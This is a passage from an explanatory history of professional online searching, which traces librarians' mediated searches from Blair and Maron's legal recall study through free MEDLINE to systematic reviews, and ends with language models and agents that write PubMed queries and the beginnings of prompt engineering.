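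Blair and Maron compared lawyers with paralegals by picking five finished requests at random and having the lawyers search them again. Average recall, the share of relevant documents found, was 15.2% for the lawyers and 10.7% for the paralegals. The lawyers did better on three requests and worse on two, and with only five requests the difference was not statistically significant. The lawyers had also already read what the paralegals found for those requests, which may have given them ideas. On this evidence, the intermediary neither helped nor did much harm.

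The searches missed relevant documents because different writers described the same thing in different words. For one request the lawyers wanted everything about an accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" together with the names of people and places. People who blamed somebody for the accident did use that word, but those who might have been at fault wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting alluded to it in an opening remark that everyone knew why they were there. On another request the searchers had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that brought up relevant documents. They once spent a 40-hour week tracing a single device through the files, stopping only because they ran out of time, and found that different writers called it the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the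 "air truck".

Searchers also lost documents when they made their queries narrower. A single common word could return more than 10,000 documents in this collection, so the searcher would add a second word with AND to get a list short enough to read. Blair and Maron gave an invented example of what this does to recall. The searcher thinks of using the first word with probability 0.6, and a relevant document contains it with probability 0.7. For the second word the figures are 0.5 and 0.6. If all of these are independent, the chance that the search finds a given relevant document is

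0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126

or about one in eight, compared with 0.42 for the first word alone. With five words and a probability of 0.7 throughout, the chance is below 3%. This makes things look worse than they were for a careful searcher, who would join several synonyms with OR before using AND, and a document that contains one of the words is often more likely to contain the others. But it does explain how a search can return a tidy, relevant list and still miss most of what is there.

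The lawyers were good judges of the documents they were shown. When Blair and Maron gave them some of the same documents again without telling them, they made almost exactly the same judgements. But they could not remember the contents of 350,000 pages well enough to notice what was missing. Blair and Maron suspected that the lawyers were mistaking high precision for high recall. The requests the lawyers accepted at the first attempt did have higher precision than average, 85.4% against 79%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The lawyers were astonished when they learned the results.

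A client's satisfaction is weak evidence that a search was good, though it can be reasonable evidence that the search was good enough. A student who needs six articles for an essay and gets six good ones has no reason to complain, and in Sullivan and colleagues' experiment, satisfied students had found as much as the librarians would have. But when a client needs nearly everything, as a defence lawyer does, or when one missed article would change a doctor's mind, satisfaction is no sign of success, and a failed search may bring no complaint.

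### How much better the professionals were

Librarians had a clear advantage over people who had recently learned to search and did so only occasionally. In Haynes and colleagues' study, they found nearly twice as many relevant articles as the clinicians did. They found few or no more than doctoral students searching their own topics or experienced clinicians. Their searches were still more precise than the experienced clinicians', which saved clients from reading irrelevant abstracts. *End‐user searching at Cranfield University* adds that a librarian could carry out more complex and comprehensive searches than research students. The evidence isn't strong, because most of the experiments were small and hardly any estimated how many relevant articles all the searchers had missed. As late as 1998, *How Well Do Physicians Use Electronic Information Retrieval Systems?* (Hersh and Hickam, 1998),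 a review of the medical studies, said that the effectiveness of these systems "has not been well assessed".

Much of the librarians' lead seems to have come from practice. Among Deschatelets's 22 intermediaries, those with more years of online searching needed less time and money for each relevant reference. McKibbon and Walker‐Dilks (1995) called practice the biggest single factor in improving the quality of searching. Librarians got this practice by searching for clients, and would get less of it as clients began to search for themselves. A doctor who searched three times a month would take years to catch up, and might never do so.

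Few clients could have told how much worse their own searches were than a librarian's. A doctor would notice a librarian's fee or the wait for an appointment, but not the nine articles missing from a list. The librarians' better results therefore gave clients only a weak reason to keep coming, and a cheaper or quicker way to search could draw them away even if its results were worse.

By 1985 librarians in many medical schools were teaching staff and students to search, and Dorsch and colleagues report that this raised the librarians' status. Ten years later McKibbon and Walker-Dilks advised libraries to give as many people as possible the most effective access to MEDLINE and to train them with feedback and practice. They also argued that the effect on patients mattered more than the quality of the search results, and saw growing evidence that patients did better when their doctors searched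 for themselves.

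## 1992 to 2005: ranked search and free access end most mediated searching

By the early 1990s many doctors, lawyers and students could search a database without going through a librarian, but most still had to write a Boolean query. Between 1992 and 1994 three large commercial services began to accept ordinary questions as well, and to rank records by estimated relevance. Westlaw, the main rival of LEXIS in legal research, introduced WIN, Dialog introduced TARGET, and Mead Data Central introduced FREESTYLE on LEXIS. Researchers had experimented with similar methods since the 1960s, according to Tenopir, and Lancaster described in 1968 how to rank documents by weighting their index terms.

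### How ranked retrieval works

A ranked system gives each record a score for how well it matches the words of the question, then sorts the records by score. A simple method is to give rare words more weight than common ones, because a rare word is a better clue to a record's subject. The British computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones published this idea in 1972. If a file holds N records and a word appears in n of them, the word's weight is

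log₁₀(N / n)

Suppose the student from the Dialog example types "stress and burnout in nurses" into a file of 300,000 records. With the same invented counts as before, the weights are:

| Word | Records containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| and, in | 300,000 | 0 |
| stress | 8,400 | 1.55 |
| nurses | 2,100 | 2.15 |
| burnout | 300 | 3.00 |

The computer adds up the weights of the words that each record contains. Five records might score as follows:

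| Record | Words matched | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout and stress in hospital nurses | stress, nurses, burnout | 6.70 |
| Emotional exhaustion on an intensive care ward | nurses, burnout (in the abstract) | 5.15 |
| Burnout and stress in schoolteachers | stress, burnout | 4.55 |
| Student nurses' stress before exams | stress, nurses | 3.70 |
| Stress in steel bridges | stress | 1.55 |

The student has typed no operators and looked up no subject terms. The words "and" and "in" don't affect the ranking because they have no weight. A Boolean search for nurses AND stress AND burnout would have returned only the first record. The ranking puts schoolteachers above student nurses, but the student can see that mistake at a glance and skip the record.

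Working systems usually score a record higher if it repeats a search word, and adjust for length so that long documents don't rank higher just because they contain more words. Some also look for phrases, which a professional searcher would have picked by hand. Croft, Turtle and Lewis, at the University of Massachusetts, found that phrases a program picked from questions in ordinary language worked nearly as well as phrases a person had selected.

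Ranking also changes what happens when a relevant document lacks one of the search words. In Blair and Maron's invented example, a relevant document contained one word with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.6. A searcher who thinks of both words and joins them with AND finds 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, of the relevant documents. A ranked search gives some score to every document with at least one of the words, which is

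1 − (0.3 × 0.4) = 88%

of them. Many of the 88% may be a long way down the list, though. If the student forgets the word "burnout", the article on the intensive care ward scores 2.15. Every record with both "stress" and "nurses" then comes ahead of it, and it ties with about 2,000 records that mention nurses but not stress. A Boolean query would have excluded the article. The ranked search includes it in a place where the student will never look. So ranked retrieval made operators unnecessary, but a searcher who knew the right synonyms still had an advantage.

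### Plain questions against expert queries

By 1994, lawyers had been searching full text with Boolean queries for about twenty years. That year, Turtle's *Natural Language vs. Boolean Query Evaluation* used legal text from Westlaw to compare Boolean queries written by expert searchers with ranked searches based on plain-language versions of the same questions. The plain-language searches did better on average. Manning and colleagues add in their textbook that the experts were Westlaw's own reference librarians and that the plain-language searches did better than theirs on most topics.

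Turtle was not neutral, because he had helped to develop ranked systems. Comparing the two methods is also awkward because a ranked list has no natural end, so the tester has to decide how far down a user would read. The test began with a question that someone had already put into words, so it measured the value of a librarian's skill with Boolean logic but not the value of the reference interview.

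Tests in medicine gave less dramatic results. In *An evaluation of interactive Boolean and natural language searching*, Hersh and Hickam had senior medical students use an online medical textbook to answer questions from doctors seeing patients. They randomly assigned each student two or three of the systems being compared, which were a Boolean system, one that matched the words of a plain question, and one that matched medical concepts. Recall and precision did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between the systems. In 1990, Robertson and Thompson had search intermediaries try both Boolean and plain-language searching, with roughly comparable results. A 1994 test by Hersh and three colleagues found that novices using a commercial plain-language system for MEDLINE did about as well as more experienced searchers using the traditional commands.

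A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that two methods are equally good, because a small test can miss a real difference. But Boolean searching did not come out clearly ahead in any of these four experiments, even when experts wrote the queries, which is bad news for anyone whose value lay in Boolean technique. This fits the experiment by Sullivan and colleagues, in which doctoral students with a little training had matched a librarian in searches on the students' own topics.

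The commercial services nevertheless kept Boolean searching. Manning and colleagues report that Boolean search was still Westlaw's default in 2005, thirteen years after WIN appeared, and that a large share of customers still used it. Many professionals liked knowing exactly why a document had or hadn't come up. Tenopir says that ranking became standard only with web search engines, which appeared after the first popular web browsers in 1993. Most people therefore probably first used ranked search on the web, for a subject they would never have taken to a librarian.

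### Free MEDLINE

MEDLINE's price came down in stages. In 1992 the National Library of Medicine began an experiment with the American College of Physicians, whose members could search as much as they liked for a fixed fee. Six other medical associations, including those for paediatricians and surgeons, later made similar deals. In March 1997 Lindberg told a congressional committee that searching might someday be free. On 26 June that year Vice President Al Gore carried out the first free search in a Senate hearing room. The library's charges had mainly covered commercial telephone networks, and the internet was cheap enough for the library to drop the charges.

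Users could choose between two websites. Internet Grateful Med, launched in 1996, had features that helped people improve a search. PubMed had a single box, like a web search engine, and attracted most of the new users, according to Dorsch and colleagues. It translated what they typed into a formal query, and from January 1998 a "Details" button displayed that query so that users could edit it and run it again. A separate browser matched everyday terms to MeSH headings, so people no longer needed to know that indexers filed heart attacks under "myocardial infarction". PubMed also linked each article to related ones, which in effect automated pearl growing. In those years it listed the newest records first instead of ranking them by relevance.

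The National Library of Medicine's own counts show how fast use grew. The first two figures below come from *NLM Newsline 1998 January-March* (1998), and the third from *NLM Online Users' Meetings 2000* (2000) by Sheldon Kotzin, who was in charge of the library's bibliographic services.

| Period | Searches |
|---|---|
| All of 1996 | 7.4 million (about 617,000 a month) |
| March 1998 | 7.6 million |
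| April 2000 | over 21 million |

In March 1998, nine months after searching became free, people ran more searches than in all of 1996. By 2000, the monthly total was about 35 times the 1996 level.

Part of this growth must have come from people who already searched MEDLINE on CD-ROM or through a commercial vendor and then moved to PubMed. The 1996 figure leaves them out because it covers only searches on the library's own computers. Free searches also add to the count faster than paid ones, because someone paying by the minute thought about a query before sending it, while a PubMed user could try five versions in a row, each counted as a search.

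Even so, the growth was too large for those explanations alone. Kotzin thought that about 40% of the searches in 2000 came from people who were neither researchers nor health professionals. That leaves roughly

60% × 21 million = 12.6 million

searches a month by researchers and professionals, about twenty times what everyone together had run on the library's system three years earlier. The other 8.4 million came from people who had hardly any access before, and who for the most part would not have had a librarian to ask.

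Medical librarians were less pleased. They had used ELHILL, the library's command system, for about 25 years, and several wrote to Lindberg with concerns when the library announced that it would phase ELHILL out. Lindberg replied that a trained user could do "almost anything" on PubMed that ELHILL allowed, and that some of the criticisms were unfounded. Dorsch and colleagues, one of whom was a senior official at the library, concede that the web systems took several years to become nearly as efficient and simple as the original Grateful Med. For several years, then, people who knew the older tools well had reason to prefer them, but newcomers who didn't know those tools far outnumbered them.

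### What happened to the searchers

Records of how many searches librarians ran for clients are harder to find than counts of PubMed searches. *Mediated Computer Search Services* gives them for a Canadian health library that charged $15 for the first database searched and $5 for each additional one. Demand peaked at 1,754 searches, about 34 a week, in 1987/88, then declined as users began to search CD-ROMs themselves. The peak came nine years before MEDLINE became free and four years before Westlaw offered ranked searching.

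The large research libraries of North America followed a similar course. *Electronic reference and reference librarians* draws on surveys of these libraries in 1991/92, 1994/95 and 1997/98. By the third survey, nearly all of them offered databases on CD-ROM and access to the web. Fewer libraries offered mediated searching, and most of those that did reported sharp falls in the number of searches. Librarians were spending more time teaching, in classes, beside the computer and at a distance. The classes covered search strategy and how to choose a database, which users still needed to know even with simpler search screens. Mercado (1999), in *Library instruction and online database searching*, adds that students now had to learn to think critically about databases and keywords. By then, users in academic libraries normally did their own searching.

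Atlas studied job advertisements in *MLA News*, the newsletter of the Medical Library Association, which show what skills employers asked for. According to Atlas, self-searching replaced mediated searching as the norm in medical libraries, and librarians moved towards other services and new roles. The advertisements studied end in 1996, so any decline they record came before free MEDLINE. They probably also lag behind the change, because a library advertises only when it has a vacancy and may keep asking for a skill for years after staff have stopped using it much.

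Medical libraries were still advertising for reference librarians in 2005, eight years after users could first search MEDLINE for free. Wu and Li collected 247 such advertisements from the same newsletter between January 2000 and December 2005, or about 41 a year. Reference posts are not the same as searching posts, and a count of vacancies doesn't show how large the profession was or what new staff did. But the continued recruitment shows that the librarian's occupation outlasted most mediated searching.

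In *The Elusive Un-Client* (July 2005), Barbara Quint wrote that the era of "intermediated searching" had become "just a History Channel project". Quint edited *Searcher*, a magazine for professional searchers that had started in 1993, when the work was already in decline. Quint thought the intermediaries had helped to end that era, because people who saw rivals getting quick and thorough information through a professional wanted some for themselves. Quint compared this to chauffeur-driven cars, which made other people want a car before Henry Ford sold them the Model T.

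Quint did not think everyone now searched well, and called it "another question" whether researchers could search well enough for their own needs. No search engine had attempted a reference interview beyond offering to correct the user's spelling. Occasional searchers couldn't keep up with changes in the systems and needed a coach available if a decision depended on the result.

Most of the editorial was advice on finding new clients. Quint suggested approaching the middle managers who ran daily operations and did not think of research as part of their jobs. She advised searchers to find out what a department was working on, prepare a small package of good articles and saved searches, and ask the manager to help improve it. These were sensible tactics, but searchers in 1980 had not needed advice on how to attract clients.

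Ojala (2023), in *Welcome Online Searcher*, describes a shift in universities from searcher to teacher. The teaching role was not secure, because it depended on users wanting to learn to search. Tenopir cites evidence that users rarely opened database companies' tutorials and help pages. Emily Fayen, Lancaster's co-author, told Tenopir that professional indexers still applied controlled vocabularies but searchers "almost never" used them.

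### What came before the fall

At least seven changes could have put intermediaries out of work, and they came at different times. The last column of this table is approximate because it is based on the Canadian library's figures, the surveys of research libraries, and Ankeny's report that librarians at Ohio State were running more searches than ever in early 1987.

| Change | When users got it | Mediated searching at the time |
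|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | Early 1980s | Growing |
| Menus, forms and cheap evening rates | 1982 to 1986 | Growing |
| CD-ROM at a flat price | Mid to late 1980s | Near its peak, then falling |
| Ranked search in commercial services | 1992 to 1994 | Falling |
| Web search engines | After 1993 | Falling |
| Free MEDLINE | June 1997 | Falling sharply |
| Links from PubMed to full articles | Trial under way in 2000 | Uncommon |

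Ranked search and free MEDLINE came too late to have started the decline. Google came later still, and had 85 employees when *ONLINE* magazine interviewed its co-founder Larry Page in 2000. Personal computers and simpler screens came early enough, and Tenopir thinks that personal computers started the movement. But Dialog, BRS and the National Library of Medicine had been selling simpler searching for several years while librarians' workload continued to rise, so these changes cannot have been enough by themselves to start the decline.

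That makes flat pricing the most likely reason growth turned into decline. Under connect-time pricing, a client could save money by hiring a fast searcher. With a disc, a slow beginner lost only time. Users could also make mistakes and try again without paying for the extra minutes, which is how people get better. National Library of Medicine staff likewise called cost the final barrier to doctors' use of MEDLINE.

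The weak point in this argument is that the discs sat in libraries. A doctor at a rural clinic gained nothing from them, and a student already at the library could as easily have gone to the reference desk. Even the clinicians whom Haynes and colleagues gave free searching on the wards did not search often. Flat prices could take away the librarian's existing clients without making searching an everyday habit. Searching became a habit only after the web put the database on the user's own desk and access then became free.

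Two cases suggest that ranked retrieval was not essential to the end of mediated searching, although it replaced the skill that intermediaries were best known for. Lawyers had searched LEXIS for themselves with Boolean queries since 1973, and use of PubMed grew more than thirtyfold without relevance ranking. In both cases, people managed with Boolean searching, or with software that wrote the query for them, once searching was convenient and somebody else was paying. Ranking mattered most on the web, where a search might match a million pages and no indexer had assigned subject terms to any of them. It also led people to expect any search to work from a few words in a box, and by 2008 Tenopir found users judging library databases by that standard.

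Full text probably had a smaller effect. When a search produced only a list of references, clients often had to go to a library for the articles, so they could easily ask for the search there too. In 1991 Grateful Med added a feature for ordering copies from a library by computer, which gave clients less reason to visit. PubMed's links to publishers' sites later removed the need to visit for readers whose institutions had subscriptions, but by then few clients still asked intermediaries to search for them.

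These dates don't show exactly how much each change contributed to the decline of mediated searching. The changes overlapped, and some made others more valuable. For example, a free database was of little use to doctors without computers, and doctors with computers had little reason to search when it cost a dollar a minute.

### Better results, or good enough

Turtle's test suggests that some users got better results than an expert would have got for them. Goldmann's textbooks of 1985 and 1992 were among the first to tell researchers to search for themselves, and Tenopir quotes a broader claim from the foreword to the second, that intermediaries "lose information because they do not understand the inquiry". But the hospital doctors in the study by Haynes and colleagues understood their own questions and still did much worse than librarians, so dropping the intermediary did not always improve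 searching.

The clearest gain was in the number of questions people looked up at all. Suppose a doctor has ten questions in a year, and on each a librarian would find 20 relevant articles. If the doctor takes only the most pressing question to the library, because of the fee and the wait, the librarian finds 20 articles and the other nine questions go unanswered. If the doctor searches alone on all ten, and finds 55% as many articles each time, as in that study, the result is

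10 × 11 = 110

articles, five and a half times as many. On the pressing question, though, the doctor now has 11 articles where the librarian would have found 20. Whether this is an improvement depends on what was in the missing nine.

Brandon Brylawski, who built the original PubMed, hoped that an average doctor could look up a topic, find "a relevant paper or two" and print them within fifteen minutes. This was a large improvement for a doctor between appointments, who would otherwise have relied on memory or a drug company's salesman. A MEDLARS analyst of 1966 would have thought it a poor search, but the doctor hardly needed to find every relevant paper.

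As searching increased, it also became clear that doctors who retrieved a dozen abstracts often had no time to read the full papers, let alone reconcile them, a problem that no search system could solve. Dorsch and colleagues say that the growing number of MEDLINE users helped create a market for regularly updated summaries of the evidence, many of which appeared in the 1990s. The people who wrote these summaries did need to find nearly every study on the question, and they often asked a librarian for help.

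## 2000 to 2026: the expert searching that remained

Most of these summaries were systematic reviews. A systematic review tries to find every study on a narrow question, such as whether weight-loss drugs improve the health of people with high blood pressure, and to draw a conclusion from all of them. The reviewers first write down the criteria a study must meet. They then search several databases, read the titles and abstracts, and combine the results of the studies that qualify. The best-known reviews come from Cochrane, an organisation founded in the early 1990s.

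A missed study can do more damage here than in most searches. *Searching for studies*, a guide for authors of similar reviews in social policy, likens the search to the data collection in an experiment, so an unrepresentative search compromises everything that follows. Suppose ten trials of equal size have tested a drug. Six found an improvement of 10 points and four found none, so the average is 6. If the search misses three of the four disappointing trials, perhaps because they appeared in obscure journals, the average becomes

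60 / 7 = 8.6

and nothing in the finished review reveals the error.

### Demand falls and returns in Denmark

*Online informationssøgning i en overgangstid* (Ellegaard, Jensen and Wallin, 2020) follows mediated searching at Danish research libraries from the 1970s onwards. Odense University Library ran searches for its staff and students free of charge, but demand still dropped sharply after peaking in 1988 and 1989, once people could search CD-ROMs themselves. This complicates the case that flat pricing caused the decline, because these clients paid nothing either way. They may have preferred the discs because they didn't have to wait or explain their question to anyone.

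Two other libraries, the Royal Library and Aalborg's, stopped running searches on request. The Danish online users' group closed in 1997 for lack of interest. Librarians tried to catalogue good websites by subject, but the sites kept moving or disappearing, so they concentrated on teaching and on short web guides to the main databases in each field.

Then medical researchers began to ask for searches again, because systematic reviews had become standard in their work and had strict rules about searching. The university library in Odense still runs some searches for a fee, and a library unit at the city's hospital did systematic searches for the national health authority. Ellegaard and colleagues call this a rebirth, but the service is small and serves only the most demanding clients.

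### Why some clients still need a searcher

Expert patent searching has also survived. An invention must be new to earn a patent, so a single earlier document can defeat an application or an existing patent. Even when Odense's librarians were at their busiest, they sent full patent investigations to specialists at the Danish patent office, who charged for the work. Drug and chemical companies were prominent among the Danish firms with their own libraries. Lawyers in a large lawsuit still have to find the relevant documents among thousands or millions, as Blair and Maron's lawyers did.

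In all these fields a missed record can have serious consequences. Searchers usually have to write down how they searched, and an outsider, such as a journal editor, a patent examiner or a judge, may ask to see that account. Company research for internal use often has no such outsider, so it is easier for someone to decide that a quick search will do.

These conditions help explain why Boolean queries, which another person can rerun and criticise line by line, survived here. The conditions also make up for clients' inability to see what a librarian would have added. A referee can't see the missing articles either, but can see that a query has no synonyms for "nurse".

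The rules demand a thorough, documented search, but many reviewers do it without a librarian. Schellinger, Sewell and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of librarian involvement on the quality of systematic reviews*, found that librarians co-authored only 2.5% of 913 dental reviews and were mentioned or acknowledged in 9%. The share is higher elsewhere. Of 640 reviews with a University of Alberta author from 2016 to 2020, Kennedy and Kung (2024), in *Bibliometric analysis of librarian involvement in systematic reviews*, counted 152 with a librarian as co-author and 125 that acknowledged one. About 45% of the social policy reviews examined in *Searching and reporting in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* mentioned no search specialist.

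Such counts miss some librarians. In a 2015 survey of review authors, *Use of Recommended Search Strategies in Systematic Reviews*, 51% said a librarian had been involved, but only 64% of those had acknowledged the help in print.

### What librarians add to a review

The same survey asked authors which of the recommended search methods they had used. Librarian involvement was associated with greater use of 65% of the methods, after adjusting for other differences between the reviews. The association was strongest for controlled vocabulary (odds ratio 3.07) and weakest for searching in more than one language (odds ratio 1.36). An odds ratio of 3.07 means that if half of the authors without a librarian had used controlled vocabulary, about three quarters of those with one would have done so. In leading general medical journals, too, reviews with a librarian as co-author had significantly higher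 odds of meeting 8 of 13 search standards than reviews with no librarian.

Careful research teams may be more likely both to invite a librarian and to search properly, so these figures probably overstate the librarian's contribution. They also measure whether reviewers followed and reported good practice, not how many more studies they found.

A randomised trial avoids the first problem. *Improving peer review of systematic reviews and related review types*, published in 2025, covered 400 manuscripts submitted to *The BMJ* and two sister journals. The editors invited a librarian or information specialist as an extra referee for a randomly chosen half. Among the revised manuscripts, the share with adequately reported searches differed by 4.4 percentage points between the groups and the share with biased searches by 0.5 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. But the journals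 rejected 98 manuscripts in the librarian group and 70 in the other, a 13.8-point difference in rejection rate that is unlikely to be due to chance.

The trial's result was disappointing for librarians as referees. It is weaker evidence about librarians as searchers, because a referee arrives after the reviewers have run the search and read the results. By then the only easy fix is to describe the search better. Repairing a bad search would mean redoing much of the review, so rejection may have been the sensible outcome.

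*Effect of librarian collaboration on otolaryngology systematic review and meta-analysis quality* cites an average of 26.9 hours of a librarian's time per review, with a median of 18.5. A tool that wrote a good search in minutes would save most of a working week on some reviews.

### A code of practice with 85 steps

Mediated searching went on for more than forty years without a written standard. In 2014 four Canadian health librarians set out to produce one, and the group grew to eight. Ballantyne Scott, Baer and colleagues (2022), in *Developing a code of practice for literature searching in health sciences*, describe how they collected 274 publications about searching, extracted every task mentioned, and tested their list on library students, researchers and working searchers. They finished the code in 2018. It has 85 steps in seven stages:

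| Stage | Steps |
|---|---|
| Client engagement | 20 |
| Initial planning | 18 |
| Scoping search (trying out approaches) | 10 |
| Planning for each database | 11 |
| The search itself | 1 |
| Evaluation | 5 |
| Reporting | 20 |

Running the search is only one of the 85 steps, and nearly half of the others concern finding out what the client needs or recording what the searcher did. Not every search needs all of them. The code has five levels, from looking up a fact at level I to supporting a systematic review at level V. Intermediaries most often do level III searches, which include finding information for the care of an individual patient. The group added this level after consulting other searchers. So some hospital librarians still do the kind of ordinary mediated searching that free MEDLINE had mostly ended.

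To check the code, the group asked 104 people how they had handled a recent search. Searchers doing similar work disagreed about which steps to take almost everywhere on the chart of their answers, though the more experienced ones agreed more. Ballantyne Scott and colleagues suspect inconsistent training. Because searchers vary this much, a comparison between a machine and "a librarian" depends a good deal on which librarian is chosen. *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies*, a 2026 comparison of ordinary librarian searches with searches built from a word-frequency tool, likewise found that results varied substantially between librarians as well as between reviews.

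### ChatGPT's first Boolean queries

A few months after ChatGPT appeared, Wang, Scells and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?*, gave it the titles of published reviews and asked for PubMed queries. They ran each query and counted how many of the relevant studies it found. On a standard set of 72 medical reviews, known as CLEF, the results were:

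| Query | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers' original query | 83% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT, one-sentence request | 13% | 5.4% |
| ChatGPT, detailed instructions and an example query | 50% | 7.5% |

A precision of 2% is normal for systematic review searches, because reviewers would rather read 50 abstracts for each useful one than miss a study. With the best prompt, ChatGPT's searches left much less to read but missed half the relevant studies.

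Adding a good example to the prompt almost quadrupled recall, while adding only a longer description of the task made hardly any difference. On the Seed Collection, a second, smaller set of 40 reviews, leading ChatGPT through the task in four steps raised recall from 13% to 52%. The same prompt could also give quite different queries on different days, and 55% of the MeSH headings in queries from the best prompt did not exist.

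The test somewhat favoured the human searchers. People had judged the relevance of only the records that the original queries found, so a good study that only ChatGPT found would not have counted. This bias can't explain a gap of 33 points, but it matters more as the gap narrows.

### Models that practise on PubMed

*Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) found that the gap in average recall had narrowed to about 15 points on both sets. Nearly all of the improvement came from one model, OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem before answering. With the same prompt on the Seed Collection, o1 reached 58% recall and the nine other models reached between 3% and 28%, compared with 72% for the original queries.

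Wang, Scells and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBool*, stopped looking for better prompts and trained a small model instead. The model wrote several queries for each of nearly 33,000 published reviews, a program ran them on PubMed, and the training rewarded the queries that did well. Besides fixed marks for a query that was correctly formed and ran without error, the main version's reward was

10 × recall + 10 × recall × log₁₀₁(1 + 100 × precision)

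A query with 80% recall and 2% precision scores 8 + 1.9 = 9.9. One with 50% recall and 8% precision, much like ChatGPT's best in 2023, scores 5 + 2.4 = 7.4. Precision counts for little until recall is high, which is how a review librarian thinks too. On CLEF the trained model did nearly as well as the original queries on average:

| Query | Average recall | Reviews with recall above 90% | Average records retrieved |
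|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewers' original query | 85% | 79% | 14,327 |
| OpenAI's o3, best prompt | 75% | 40% | 663 |
| AutoBool | 84% | 51% | 818 |

At 30 seconds a record, reading 14,327 records takes about 119 hours and reading 818 takes about 7. AutoBool's query is plainly better for many purposes. But for a reviewer who needs nearly everything, the third column matters more, and there the original queries are well ahead. AutoBool missed a substantial part of the evidence on more reviews than the original queries did, which its average doesn't show, and the reviewer has no easy way to tell which reviews those are.

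The original queries had a smaller lead on the Seed Collection. Their average recall was 72%, against 70% for o3 and 68% for AutoBool, but AutoBool exceeded 90% recall on more reviews than the original queries did.

After training, the plainest prompt gave the best recall, and the careful instructions that had helped untrained models no longer did. Better prompting can still help people without a trained model. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (Nasser, 2026) splits the work into a chain of prompts that follows a librarian's procedure, and reports average recall of 0.9 on part of one dataset. Outside medicine, *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (Achkar, Gollub and Potthast, 2026) still found clear limits when models wrote a query in one attempt.

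### Asking a chatbot for the studies

Most people with a medical question will ask a chatbot for the evidence, and will never write a Boolean query or ask a model for one. In July 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues tested three chatbots with web search on questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews (*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, 2026). They asked the chatbots to list the original studies on each question, and compared the lists with the studies that Cochrane's reviewers had included.

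The average answer contained 39% of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 63%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 found 37% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 17%. How users described themselves mattered far less than which chatbot they used. Those who said they were researchers got 43%, and those who said they were patients got 36%.

For a patient, or a doctor between appointments, GPT-5.5's list is a remarkable result from one question, and much better than the relevant paper or two Brylawski hoped for, but it would not be enough for a review. The chatbots also favoured large trials, and each doubling of a trial's size raised by 50% the odds that at least one answer would include it. Large trials tend to be more reliable, so the bias may do little harm to a quick answer, but a reviewer who also wants the small trials would have to find them another way. The researchers used the ordinary chat mode and did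 not test the slower research modes, which might have found more.

### An agent that tests its own searches

Aaron Tay, a librarian who writes about search tools, thought the early tests of ChatGPT were unfair. Researchers had asked the model to write a query from memory, without letting it search PubMed or look up headings, and no librarian works that way. At a conference in 2024, Tay asked one study's author why they had not given the model those tools, and was told it would be a lot of work for little reward. In 2026 Tay used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a system with those tools himself.

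The agent begins with the review question and a few papers known to be relevant. It looks up real MeSH headings and checks which ones indexers assigned to the known papers, much as a searcher did in pearl growing. It then writes a query, runs it on PubMed and checks whether it retrieves the known papers. If one is missing, the agent looks for the term that would have found it, revises the query and tries again.

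An ordinary program, separate from the model, checks every heading in the final query against the official MeSH list and rejects any that don't exist. Tay found that telling a model never to invent headings reduces the problem but, unlike the program, can't guarantee that none get through. The invented headings of 2023 were therefore fairly easy to eliminate, but the program can't tell whether a real heading is the right one for the question.

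That judgement caused Tay more trouble than the programming. One tool searched so widely for possible headings that it kept timing out. The model produced sensible fixes, such as saving earlier results and running requests in parallel. Tay eventually realised that an experienced review librarian would first have asked whether such a wide search was worthwhile, since two lookups are plenty for some concepts and others need many more. The model could produce convincing arguments for either choice.

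Tay says the agent does not match the best review librarians. Its main versions take half an hour or more, use a great deal of computing, and have become too complicated for Tay to follow without the model's help. Tay also cannot show that the complicated versions beat the simple ones. When Tay asked two strong recent models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, for a search strategy using only ordinary web search and the highest effort setting, their queries were often not much worse than the agent's. These informal tests suggest that models may soon provide part of what a specially built harness adds. Tay also argues that librarians are wrong to liken prompting to searching Dialog.

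A company has reported much better figures for a similar agent. *An Agentic Workflow for Developing High-Sensitivity PubMed Search Strategies for Evidence Synthesis*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Nowak, Sadowska and colleagues, describes an agent that was given only each review's written criteria for including studies. Across 13 reviews, it found 287 of the 291 included studies that were in PubMed, a recall of 98.6%. It also retrieved 52,402 other records, about 4,000 per review, which is a lot to read but not unusual for the field. The researchers work for the firm that built the agent, no librarian searched the same questions for comparison, and a test on new reviews was still under way.

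If results like these hold up, people will no longer need a librarian to write the query. But the agent started from criteria that a review team had already settled, much as Turtle's test started from ready-made questions. Twenty of the Canadian code's steps come before the criteria are settled. A librarian may also still have to decide when a search has gone far enough, and answer for it to a journal.

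That could be far less work than there is now. Tay points out that once an expert's method runs as software, many more people can use it and fewer experts are needed for the same number of searches. Juniors would also lose the routine work on which they learned to recognize a bad search.

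## 2020 to 2026: prompt engineering as a job and as a technique

Including an example query, which almost quadrupled ChatGPT's recall in 2023, was already an established technique by then. People had been collecting such techniques since 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt translations, summaries and simple sums without special training if the user set out the request in the right way. Prompt engineering began as the search for effective ways to set out requests, and for a year or two it looked like a well-paid profession.

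### Why early models rewarded careful wording

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to continue text, with no further training to follow instructions. Someone who typed a question might get an answer or more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. The user had to write the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with the answer.

The most reliable method was to put worked examples in the prompt. A hotel manager who wanted to sort guests' comments might type:

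- The lift was out of order again. Complaint.
- The receptionist found my lost glasses. Praise.
- Nobody answered the phone for an hour.

The most likely continuation is the word "Complaint". The manager hasn't explained the task, but the pattern shows what it is and that the answer should be a single word. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and they call a prompt with no examples zero-shot. Before this, getting a program to sort comments usually required training a model on thousands of labeled examples.

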